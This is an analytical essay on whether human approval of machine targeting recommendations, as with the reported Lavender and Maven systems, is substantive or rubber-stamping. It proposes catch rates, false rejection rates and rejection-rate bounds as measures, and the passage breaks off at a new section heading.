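# Measuring whether human approval of machine targeting recommendations is substantive

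## Machine target recommendations and the person who approves them

Several armed forces use software to help choose what they attack. The software combines intelligence from many sources and picks out people, buildings or vehicles that may be lawful targets. A soldier or officer then decides whether to act on the result. Israel and the United States, whose systems have drawn the most public attention, both insist that people make the final decision. Critics answer that a person can approve a target without checking it. Both can be true, and the dispute is hard to settle because an approval leaves the same signature or mouse click whether the approver spent an hour with the evidence or never opened it.

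A recommendation here is a machine output that proposes a person, object or place as a target for a human to approve or reject. The software that produces it is a decision support system, which analyses data and proposes or ranks options but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target with no further human action. The approver is the person whose decision lets the recommendation go forward, and there may be several in sequence. Rubber-stamping is approval that the approver would have given whether or not the evidence supported the recommendation. A rubber-stamped recommendation can still be correct, but this kind of approval does not filter out wrong ones.

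### From sensor to strike

Armed forces collect far more data than their analysts can look at. In 2022 an executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. So software goes through the data first, and then people take over. The details differ between armed forces and are partly secret, but Israel's military, the IDF (2024), has published an outline of its procedure, last updated in October 2026. The rough sequence below combines that outline with general military practice.

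1. Drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications, informants and captured documents supply raw data.
2. Software merges the data and flags something. It may draw a box around a vehicle in a video feed, or link a name to other names, phones and addresses.
3. An intelligence analyst examines the recommendation and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target.
4. An authorised intelligence officer approves or refuses the analyst's proposal.
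5. Planners choose a weapon and a time and estimate the harm to civilians. A legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the strike would be lawful.
6. An operational commander weighs all this and decides whether to strike.
7. The unit takes any remaining precautions, carries out the strike and assesses the damage.

Approval happens at least three times here, in steps 3, 4 and 6. Usually the legal adviser only advises, and the commander decides. American joint doctrine similarly separates vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence, from validation, which checks that the target is lawful under the rules in force and still worth striking.

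When a target needs three approvals, how much safety the second and third add depends on what those approvers look at. A commander normally sees a prepared package with a photograph, a location, a summary of why the target is military and an estimate of civilian harm, but not the raw intercepts. The IDF stresses that the officers who identify targets are not the ones who decide to strike them. That separation protects civilians if the commander's staff check the underlying evidence. If they accept the analyst's conclusion without checking it, and the analyst did the same with the software's, all three approvals depend on one machine output.

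### Automation bias and the duty to verify

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its output instead of finding and weighing evidence themselves. Psychologists named this tendency automation bias in the 1990s, while studying pilots and students in flight simulators. Their subjects followed wrong advice even when their instruments contradicted it, and they overlooked problems that the automated aid had not flagged. An analyst can make both mistakes. The first leads to approval of a bad recommendation. The second is subtler, and happens when nobody looks for a reason to doubt a building's file because it carries no warning.

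Automation bias is a habit of mind, and rubber-stamping can happen without it. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its recommendations without checking them, because a superior has ordered it or because two hundred more are waiting. Training might reduce the bias, but it would do little for an officer who has no time or permission to check.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military and not civilian. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds states regardless of ratification. The IDF also lists feasible precautions among its own obligations. "Feasible" means practicable under the circumstances at the time,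 including military ones, so a planner with a week to prepare can be expected to verify more than a crew under fire. It is less clear how far a commander who chose a fast tempo may cite lack of time as a reason for verifying less.

The duty falls on people, though they may use software to fulfil it. The treaty sets no minimum review time or number of sources or reviewers, so a finding that someone did or did not do "everything feasible" needs evidence of what that person did.

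### The Lavender accounts and the Israeli reply

The argument about rubber-stamping gained a concrete case on 3 April 2024, when the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). The investigation reported the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system named Lavender that rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

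According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war for the use of Lavender's lists, and did not require anyone to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for a person's score. One of them said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, which was enough to confirm that the target was male. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check would miss almost any other mistake, such as the listing of a male teacher or policeman who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone.

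The officers also said that intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90 percent of them right about the person's affiliation. The army then authorised the system's wide use, knowing that about one identification in ten was wrong. This error rate applies to the machine's output before human review, so it helps indicate how many recommendations a careful approver should have refused.

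Fortune (2024), which summarised these accounts the next day, could not verify them. The figure of 20 seconds is one officer's recollection of their own routine. No outsider has seen a computer record that would confirm it, and it leaves out any time colleagues spent on the same person earlier or later in the chain. The accounts also concern the opening phase of the war and mainly low-ranking suspects, for whom the army reportedly asked for less checking than for commanders. However, the officers were describing their own conduct in unflattering terms, and people seldom invent such accounts.

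The IDF responded immediately, and The Guardian published the full text as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF began by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact", without specifying which. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said that under its directives analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that each strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm.

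The IDF did not mention the 20 seconds, the check that the target was male, or the sample and its error rate in its reply. It set out what the rules require, whereas the officers had described what they and their colleagues did, so much of their account went unaddressed. The same is true of the longer account that the IDF has kept up to date since June 2024, which calls "completely false" the claim that its systems select targets autonomously. Abraham's sources had said that a human being was involved at the decisive step, and complained about how little that person did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two versions on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

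The two sides disagree on one point. Abraham's sources said that officers had no obligation to examine the basis for Lavender's markings. The IDF maintains that nobody may attack a person solely for being in the database, and that an analyst must thoroughly examine, and an authorised officer approve, any suggestion from Habsora ("the Gospel"), a sister tool that proposes buildings and other objects. Both accounts may be true, since a wartime order may have relaxed the standing procedure for junior suspects, or units may have ignored it. The orders in force in October 2023 would show which, but they are not public.

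In December 2024, an Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that recommendations that survive an analyst's vetting go into a "target bank", according to The Jerusalem Post. This implies that analysts reject some recommendations, but the official did not say how many.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The American system is larger, and there have been fewer leaks about it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew because of employee protests, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. Maven's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, class as a decision support system. CSIS estimates from reported growth rates that the system now has roughly 80,000 users.

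Maven displays its data on a map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user can select a box, see which aircraft or missile units are in range, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects, all within the program. Maven's recommendations thus cover both what may be a target and how to hit it. Large language models, until recently Anthropic's Claude, let users question the data in ordinary English and ask for courses of action. Analysts remain responsible for validating the machine's labels, which CSIS says Maven makes "quick and straightforward", though whether that speed is desirable depends on what the validation leaves out.

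The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven from the first day. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. On 11 March, when the total had passed 5,500, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, released a video about his forces' AI tools. DefenseScoop quoted him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the next sentence, Cooper said that the tools could turn processes that once took hours or days into seconds. Other commanders have made similar statements. One of them, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, called the difference between AI that supports the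 kill chain, the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and AI that controls it "the critical distinction".

Cooper did not specify which processes now take seconds, and the effect on human review depends on which they are. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and about 3 percent analysing it. If software now assembles the data, a person could think longer about each target and the whole process would still be faster. That is the best argument for these systems, and the IDF makes a version of it when it says that its tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

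The time saved can also go into more targets or fewer staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, believes that in Iran the time saved went into more targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026), he calls the time that operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small" and predicts mistakes. Like Cooper, he offers no measurement.

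### The same step in two versions

In both cases, the accusers and the accused disagree about the moment when a person looks at the software's output and approves it. The accused call it an independent examination or a final human decision, and the accusers call it a stamp. Both militaries have since added to the record, though mostly on procedure. The IDF's October 2026 update explains who must approve what. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, including functions that flag inconsistent intelligence. The changes followed a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into that strike.

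Studies of strike results cannot establish whether human approval was substantive. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. These findings count against the systems but reveal little about the approver. Civilians may die because nobody checked the recommendation, because somebody checked it carefully against an outdated file, or because a commander knew the likely toll and accepted it.

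An analyst writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims, including those by +972, unless the IDF opens its systems to full access. The American case is no easier to judge. Neither military has published how many recommendations its analysts reject, how long they spend on each one, which evidence they open before deciding, or how often a second reviewer who had not seen the first answer would agree. Software that handles a target from detection to strike on a single screen could routinely record the first three.

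## What makes an approval substantive

An approval is substantive if the approver would probably have rejected the recommendation if the available evidence had not supported it. Suppose an analyst approves a strike on a warehouse because intercepts and imagery show rockets inside. The approval is substantive if the analyst would have refused if the intercepts and imagery had shown sacks of flour instead. Otherwise it is a rubber stamp, even though the rockets were there.

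The definition is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened under different circumstances. Philosophers developed similar tests for other purposes. In their work on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza held that people are responsible for an act only if the process behind it responds to reasons. The general idea, according to *Reasons responsiveness and the challenge of irrelevance*, is that the person would refrain "in a range of possible scenarios" that contain a sufficient reason not to act. In Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which has a similar structure, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

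Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, joined the two ideas and applied them to weapons. They imagine a soldier using some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method is reliable if it would indicate children when they are there and not when they are absent. Their account covers the whole system of people and machines, so the reasons of designers or legislators can count too. The definition used here is narrower and applies to the approver, because Israel and the United States point to that person.

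"Available evidence" means what the armed force holds or could feasibly obtain before the decision, not just what is on the approver's screen. Otherwise, when the screen shows only the machine's conclusion, the evidence would always support the recommendation and every approval would pass.

Whether an approval is substantive also depends on what the reviewer checks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow behind the wolves. The 20-second check in the Lavender accounts had a similar flaw, because reviewers checked the target's sex and not whether the target belonged to an armed group.

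### Authority, blame, agreement and luck

A regulation or a login can easily establish who has the formal authority to reject a recommendation, but not whether that person would use it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that the phrase sets no standard for what the human does, so even someone who is asleep counts as in the loop. One of its examples is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies each target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon to fire.

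Legal responsibility can fall on people who had little chance of preventing the harm. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but as DiNapoli recounts, the US transport safety board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. When a military names the approver as responsible for a strike, it decides whom to blame if the strike goes wrong, but the approval may still be a formality.

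Agreement with the machine is ambiguous too. An approver who accepts 98 recommendations out of 100 may be approving them without scrutiny, or the machine may be very good. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends deference to AI as long as the person stays ready to step in when evidence emerges that the system is mistaken or outside its domain. Disagreement is also ambiguous. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) mentions that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override a system just to feel needed.

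A correct outcome can be luck. At Lavender's reported accuracy, an officer who approved every name unread would have been right nine times in ten. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a tennis example. A viewer sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, turns off the television, and concludes that he is the champion. Rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's match, but Federer goes on to win this year's as well. The viewer's belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

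### Four hard cases

An approval made within seconds can be substantive. Sterz and colleagues consider a person who presses the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker to have made a real decision. Similarly, an approver might see a drone feed of a launcher firing rockets from an open field and agree to a strike within three seconds. That approval is substantive if the approver would have refused just as quickly had the feed shown a school bus in the same field. An approver who presses the button whenever the software draws a box is responding to the box, and would approve a strike on the bus too.

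Suppose a commander spends an hour reviewing the usual prepared package, which describes the man as a senior militant but leaves out the raw intercepts. If the intercepts are about another man with the same name, the commander cannot discover this from the package. The approval is therefore not a substantive check on the man's identity, though it may be one on the choice of weapon or the danger to his neighbours.

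An approver does not have to see everything. DiNapoli compares that demand to insisting that a conductor play every instrument in the orchestra. The commander can rely on an analyst who has read the intercepts, in which case the analyst is the one who checks the target's identity. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people working within such a system must find out whether it allows them to do what they ought to do. For a commander, that would include knowing what the analysts read.

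It is harder to judge whether an approval was substantive when the data is stale. A careful approver might compare three sources that all describe a building as a barracks, when in fact the soldiers left months ago and a clinic has moved in. If the force had no newer information and could not feasibly have obtained any, the approval was substantive but mistaken. If a short search would have found last week's imagery in another unit's database, the available evidence did not support the strike, and the approver still approved it. One lapse does not make someone a rubber stamp, since the definition includes the qualifier "probably". But an approver who never looks for newer information will approve every target whose file is out of date.

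The last case is an officer who has the time, the raw evidence and full authority to refuse, but whose two predecessors lost their posts after refusing. This officer is able to reject a bad recommendation but is not likely to. Fischer and Ravizza list coercive threats among the things that cut the link between a person's reasons and actions. Milder pressure can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let an output stand if overriding it means filing a report. The EU data-protection supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes operators who hold back from overriding a recommendation for fear that it will turn out to be correct. In war that fear is stronger, because a fighter whom the officer spares may kill someone the next day. Some officers would refuse regardless, and their approvals are substantive, but an army cannot assume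 that all its approvers would do the same.

The definition also applies poorly to some decisions. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. For example, they may not settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and careful commanders with the same file may disagree. It may then make no sense to say that the approver should have rejected the recommendation. The test is clearest where there is a fact to get right, such as whether a man is a fighter or a building is a barracks.

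### Catch rate and false rejection rate

No one can rerun a single decision with different evidence, but over many decisions some recommendations are wrong, and how an approver handles them reveals the habit. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the approver rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the approver rejects. A good approver needs a high catch rate and a low false rejection rate, which correspond roughly to the two halves of Nozick's condition. Even an excellent approver will miss some wrong recommendations because all the available evidence supports them, as with the clinic with no newer file.

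Both rates come from signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applied the theory to a person deciding, with an automated aid, whether to engage a target or abort. The rates are usually called the "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate", but the meanings of these terms vary. A hit is the acceptance of correct advice in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), but the rejection of a wrong recommendation in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee recommendations.

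Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The table shows how four imaginary approvers would handle them. The suspicious approver's rates come from *Beyond Accuracy*, which uses them to explain the two measures.

| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
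| Rejects one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Suspicious | 99% | 58% | 1 | 522 |
| Careful | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 |

The random approver rejects 100 recommendations, as many as a perfect approver would, and still approves 90 of the 100 wrong ones. The suspicious approver stops nearly every error but also rejects more than half of the valid targets. Rejecting valid targets does harm too, because a launcher that nobody strikes can fire again, and commanders will look for ways around an approver who objects to most recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that a test of how well people check AI-assisted work must count the true statements they wrongly change as well as the errors they catch, because scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion.

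The theory turns the two rates into a measure of skill, called sensitivity or d′, and a measure of leaning, called the criterion or c:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A positive c means the approver leans towards approval, and a negative c means they lean towards rejection. The random approver has a d′ of zero. The careful approver has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.4, and the suspicious one has a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of −1.3. The careful and suspicious approvers have a similar ability to tell good recommendations from bad, but the suspicious one needs much less doubt to refuse.

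Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this distinction to oversight, separating the ability to detect a faulty output from the tendency to report one. The distinction also explains why a substantive approver must be both able and likely to reject. Better evidence and training can raise sensitivity, but they would do little for the officer whose predecessors lost their posts, who may see the errors perfectly well but whose criterion has moved towards approval. The right criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The worse it is to kill a civilian by mistake, the less doubt an approver should need before refusing.

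A rejection can also be correct by luck, as when an approver sends back a file because the coordinates are in the wrong format, without noticing that the target is a civilian. *Beyond Accuracy* accounts for this by recording whether an overseer that rejects a wrong recommendation also names the criterion the recommendation violated, which the study calls a "right-reason hit".

### Conditions for a real decision

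Most official and scholarly accounts begin with what a person needs to decide properly. Khyati Singh's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes three tests for targeting. The comprehension test requires the operator to be able to explain why the system recommends the target and what the system's weaknesses are, for instance that it cannot tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. The time test requires that the operator have long enough for a meaningful legal assessment. The legal agency test requires that a human make the final decision and be able to dismiss any recommendation, including one with high statistical confidence.

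A NATO team identified six dimensions of control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Boardman and McNeish describe these as matters of degree in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Neither this list nor Singh's includes the person's willingness to refuse, but Sterz and colleagues do include it. They require an overseer to have causal power, sufficient knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to do the job properly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds protection by the organisation to a list of expertise, time, evidence and authority, and calls arrangements that only look like supervision "fictional human oversight".

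Data-protection law also has to distinguish substantive from nominal human involvement, because it treats decisions made by software alone differently from decisions that involve a person. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the British regulator, requires that a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. The regulator applied this test to employers that use software to score job applicants. Most of them believed that the software only supported their decisions, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated that they were using it to make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

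An inspector can check many of the conditions for substantive approval before the first strike, by looking at staffing, access rights and orders. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of how well the oversight works. A missing condition can rule out substantive approval, since nobody can catch an error in intercepts they cannot read. But an officer may have an hour to review a recommendation, full access and complete authority, and use none of them.

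The catch rate measures whether the conditions had their intended effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise define effective oversight by its results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They also distinguish detecting errors from the harder goal of intervening on wrong outputs while trusting sound ones, which requires a low false rejection rate as well as a high catch rate. If the conditions are in place but the catch rate is still low, the cause may be automation bias or a kind of pressure the checklist omitted.

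### Santoro's objection

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, believes individual approval is the wrong place to look for control. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that a late human override is the least reliable way to correct a targeting system, especially in high-stakes decisions, where time is short and information is poor.

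In the article's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a white van comes into view. Operators judge it by its movements, its timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, they can go into a model, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition under stress. A situation too novel for the model will probably be too novel for the operator as well. Santoro therefore wants the balance between missed threats and harm to civilians to be set in advance, in doctrine and law. The people on duty would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements.

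Santoro is right that the balance between the two errors should not depend on which officer is on shift. That balance is called the criterion in signal detection, and an army can set a policy for it. The objection is also persuasive for engagements that last seconds, but weaker for planned targets, which staff may consider for hours or days. In that time an approver can get information the model never had, for example by calling a unit that can see the house.

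System-level control can also fail to protect people. The Israeli army reportedly chose to use Lavender widely despite its known error rate, which is the general kind of advance decision about acceptable error that Santoro recommends. Santoro could reply that the army set the balance badly, but after that decision, individual review was the main remaining protection for a man listed by mistake. The ICO similarly points out that human work on the design of hiring software comes long before any decision about a particular applicant, so it cannot directly change that decision.

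Even if Santoro is right about late overrides, a state that cites human approval as its safeguard must be able to show that the approval works. Ben Green, whose criticism of oversight policies Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule depends on them to do it. The EDPS recommends that an organisation whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is in effect deciding by itself. If Santoro is right, measured catch rates will be low, and governments will have to defend their strikes by citing the machine's accuracy and the quality of its testing, for which Santoro also wants "demonstrable evidence". Santoro's monitors would also need a way to learn about errors, and during a war the refusals of people who examine individual targets are one of the few sources of that information.

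### Why every indicator is a proxy

A computer log can show that an officer approved a target at 09:14, but not what the officer would have done with worse evidence. The catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, would come close to measuring this, but in wartime an army often does not know which recommendations were wrong. A strike may destroy the evidence, and the army may not investigate a target further after an officer rejects it.

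Outsiders therefore have to rely on proxies, which are measurable signs that usually accompany a real check. Approvers who check take time, open the evidence and sometimes refuse, and a second reviewer tends to agree with them. Planted test cases come closest to measuring the check directly because they put a known error in front of the approver, but they cover only the kinds of error that the testers thought of.

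A proxy is useful only while it tracks what it stands for, and once people know what the inspector counts, they can game it. If headquarters announces that it will monitor rejections, a unit can reject a few weak recommendations a week that it never meant to act on. If there is a minimum review time, an officer can leave the file open without reading it.

The other way a proxy fails is that reviewers unintentionally adapt to their workload, which can happen even when no one is inspecting them. The ICO gives the example of a recruiting manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but in practice concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as rubber-stamped, although a person made every one of them.

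Something similar can happen over months. Sterz and colleagues cite research on "learned carelessness", which may develop when a reliable system has run for a while without bad consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but says it turns into rubber-stamping under pressure for throughput. An approver with a long queue may keep opening the same documents in the same order but stop reading them, and the log will look the same as when they were reading. Keeping the indicator secret makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent this. Interviews may not reveal it either, because the approver may sincerely believe that every target still gets a proper check.

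## Rejection rates

The rejection rate is the share of recommendations that approvers refuse. It is the easiest indicator to collect, because any system that stores decisions already holds the numbers. It is also an intuitive measure, since officers who never refuse anything seem to have handed the decision to the machine.

Hospitals have long measured the share of computer alerts that doctors dismiss, and data-protection officials now propose a similar measure for automated decisions in general. European guidelines require human oversight of such decisions to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes this phrase but concedes that nobody has fully defined "meaningful". The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives "error detection rate" and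 "override frequency" as examples of performance indicators for oversight. The error detection rate is the catch rate, and measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Evaluators may be tempted to substitute override frequency because it only requires counting overrides.

A high override rate is as ambiguous as a low one, because it may reflect careful approvers or a poor machine. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly is poorly designed and should not be deployed until someone has dealt with the risks.

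### Rejections out of how many?

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets in a month. Analysts drop 150 of them, the authorising intelligence officers send back another 40, and the commander refuses 8 of the 810 that remain. The commander's rejection rate is about 1 percent, but the rate for the whole chain is 19.8 percent. Both figures are correct, so a military spokesman could cite the higher one and a critic the lower.

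The machine error rate should be compared with the rejection rate for the whole chain, because it also covers recommendations that no human has seen yet. A single approver's rejection rate should be compared with the error rate among the files that reach that person. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the analysts and intelligence officers removed 90 of those, only 10 wrong ones reached the commander, and a rejection rate of 1 percent might be about right.

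An army also has to decide what counts as a rejection. Instead of simply approving or rejecting a strike, a commander may ask for newer imagery, postpone it until night or choose a smaller bomb. A file may lapse because the target moved before anyone opened it, and counting lapsed files as rejections will make an overloaded unit look strict. Commanders also reject strikes because no aircraft is free, which has nothing to do with whether the machine was right.

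### The arithmetic

Let e be the machine error rate, h the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Out of N recommendations, eN are wrong, and the approver rejects a share h of them. The remaining (1 − e)N are correct, and the approver rejects a share f of those. Adding the two groups of rejections and dividing by N gives the rejection rate r:

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. With a catch rate of 80 percent and a false rejection rate of 2 percent instead of 5, the careful approver rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 18 correct ones, 98 in all. The table compares this approver with one who rejects 98 recommendations at random, and with the two extremes possible for 98 rejections.

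| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Total rejections | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejection is right | 98% | 0% | 98 | 2 |
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 98 | 20 |
| Random | 9.8% | 9.8% | 98 | 90 |
| Every rejection is a mistake | 0% | 10.9% | 98 | 100 |

The last approver is unlikely but possible. An officer who wrongly distrusts one good informant, rejecting every file that relies on that informant and approving all the rest, would be close to this case.

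So 98 rejections are compatible with anything from 2 wrong approvals to 100. The equation has three unknowns, and measuring e still leaves two. This also makes rejection rates hard to compare over time. If the software improves and its error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the careful approver's rejection rate drops from 9.8 percent to about 3.6 percent. An outsider who saw only the rejection rate might conclude that the approver had become lax, even though the approver is as good as before.

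### What a low rate can prove

One conclusion does follow from the rejection rate, provided the machine error rate is known. The share of all recommendations that are both wrong and approved is e − e·h. The term e·h is the share that the approver rightly rejects, and it cannot be larger than r, the share that the approver rejects for any reason. So if r is below e:

wrong approvals ≥ e − r

In other words, ten rejections cannot remove more than ten errors. It also follows that the catch rate can be at most r/e.

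Abraham's sources reported a 10 percent error rate for Lavender. The IDF has published no rejection rate, but if approvers refused a hypothetical 1 percent of the names, then of every 1,000 recommendations, 100 would be wrong and 10 would be refused. Even if all ten refusals were right, at least 90 wrong recommendations would go through, so the catch rate could not exceed 10 percent. If the army reviewed the ten refusals and found that eight were right, it would know that the catch rate was 8 percent.

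The accuracy of the minimum share of wrong approvals depends on the estimate of the error rate, e. If a sample of 400 names contains 10 percent errors, the true rate probably lies between about 7 and 13 percent, so with a 1 percent rejection rate the minimum is probably between about 6 and 12 percent. The sample must also come from the same kind of recommendations that the approvers saw. An error rate from a quiet year, or from a list of senior commanders, may be far too low for a list of junior suspects in wartime. Refusals for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of aircraft, are less of a problem. They raise the rejection rate, r, which makes the minimum lower than it could be but still valid.

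The formula gives a minimum for wrong approvals, not careless ones, since even a diligent reader will approve a wrong file if all the evidence supports it. A rejection rate far below the error rate therefore shows that human review does not remove most of the machine's mistakes, but not that the reviewers failed to read the files. When r is equal to or greater than e, the formula gives no minimum.

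### A court that hardly ever refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the government may put suspected foreign agents under surveillance. In the Attorney General's annual statistics for Congress, the court appeared to approve more than 99 percent of applications. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), explained in two letters to senators why this number was misleading.

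The government normally submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court staff lawyer studies the draft, often telephones the government's lawyers with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing, file the application unchanged or drop it. The annual statistics cover only the applications that the government files in final form, after it has learned what the judge thinks.

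The court refused less than 1 percent of final applications, but it had only just begun to count changes made before that stage. From July to September 2013, its questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters, either to the information the government provided or to the powers it received. This figure excludes corrections of typing errors.

Walton admitted that it can be "a judgment call" whether a change is substantial and the court alone caused it. The court was also counting its own interventions, for senators who were asking how it worked. Law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the figure was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of resistance the court had put up. That seems too harsh, because the figure rules out the simplest reading of the 99 percent, in which judges sign whatever arrives. But Vladeck is right that the kind of change matters,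 and the 24.4 percent does not distinguish a shorter surveillance period from an extra paragraph of background. Walton also gave no number for the drafts that the government dropped after hearing that a judge would not approve them, which would be the closest thing to a true rejection rate.

In a footnote, Walton compared the surveillance court with judges who handle ordinary criminal wiretaps. From 2008 to 2012, those judges did not authorise 5 of 13,593 requests, or about 0.04 percent. The surveillance court looks strict by comparison, but the 0.04 percent may leave out weak requests too, because Walton described the ordinary procedure as very similar, with drafts before final applications.

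A targeting staff can also filter out proposals before they reach the commander. For example, a legal adviser tells a planner that the commander will never approve a daytime strike next to a market, so the planner moves it to three in the morning or shelves it. The commander then approves every proposal that remains. A rejection rate near zero is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless it is accompanied by a count of the proposals that staff returned, changed or withdrew beforehand. A military that cites these informal checks in its defence should be able to produce that count, as the court did within months.

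### Polish job centres and Catalan prisons

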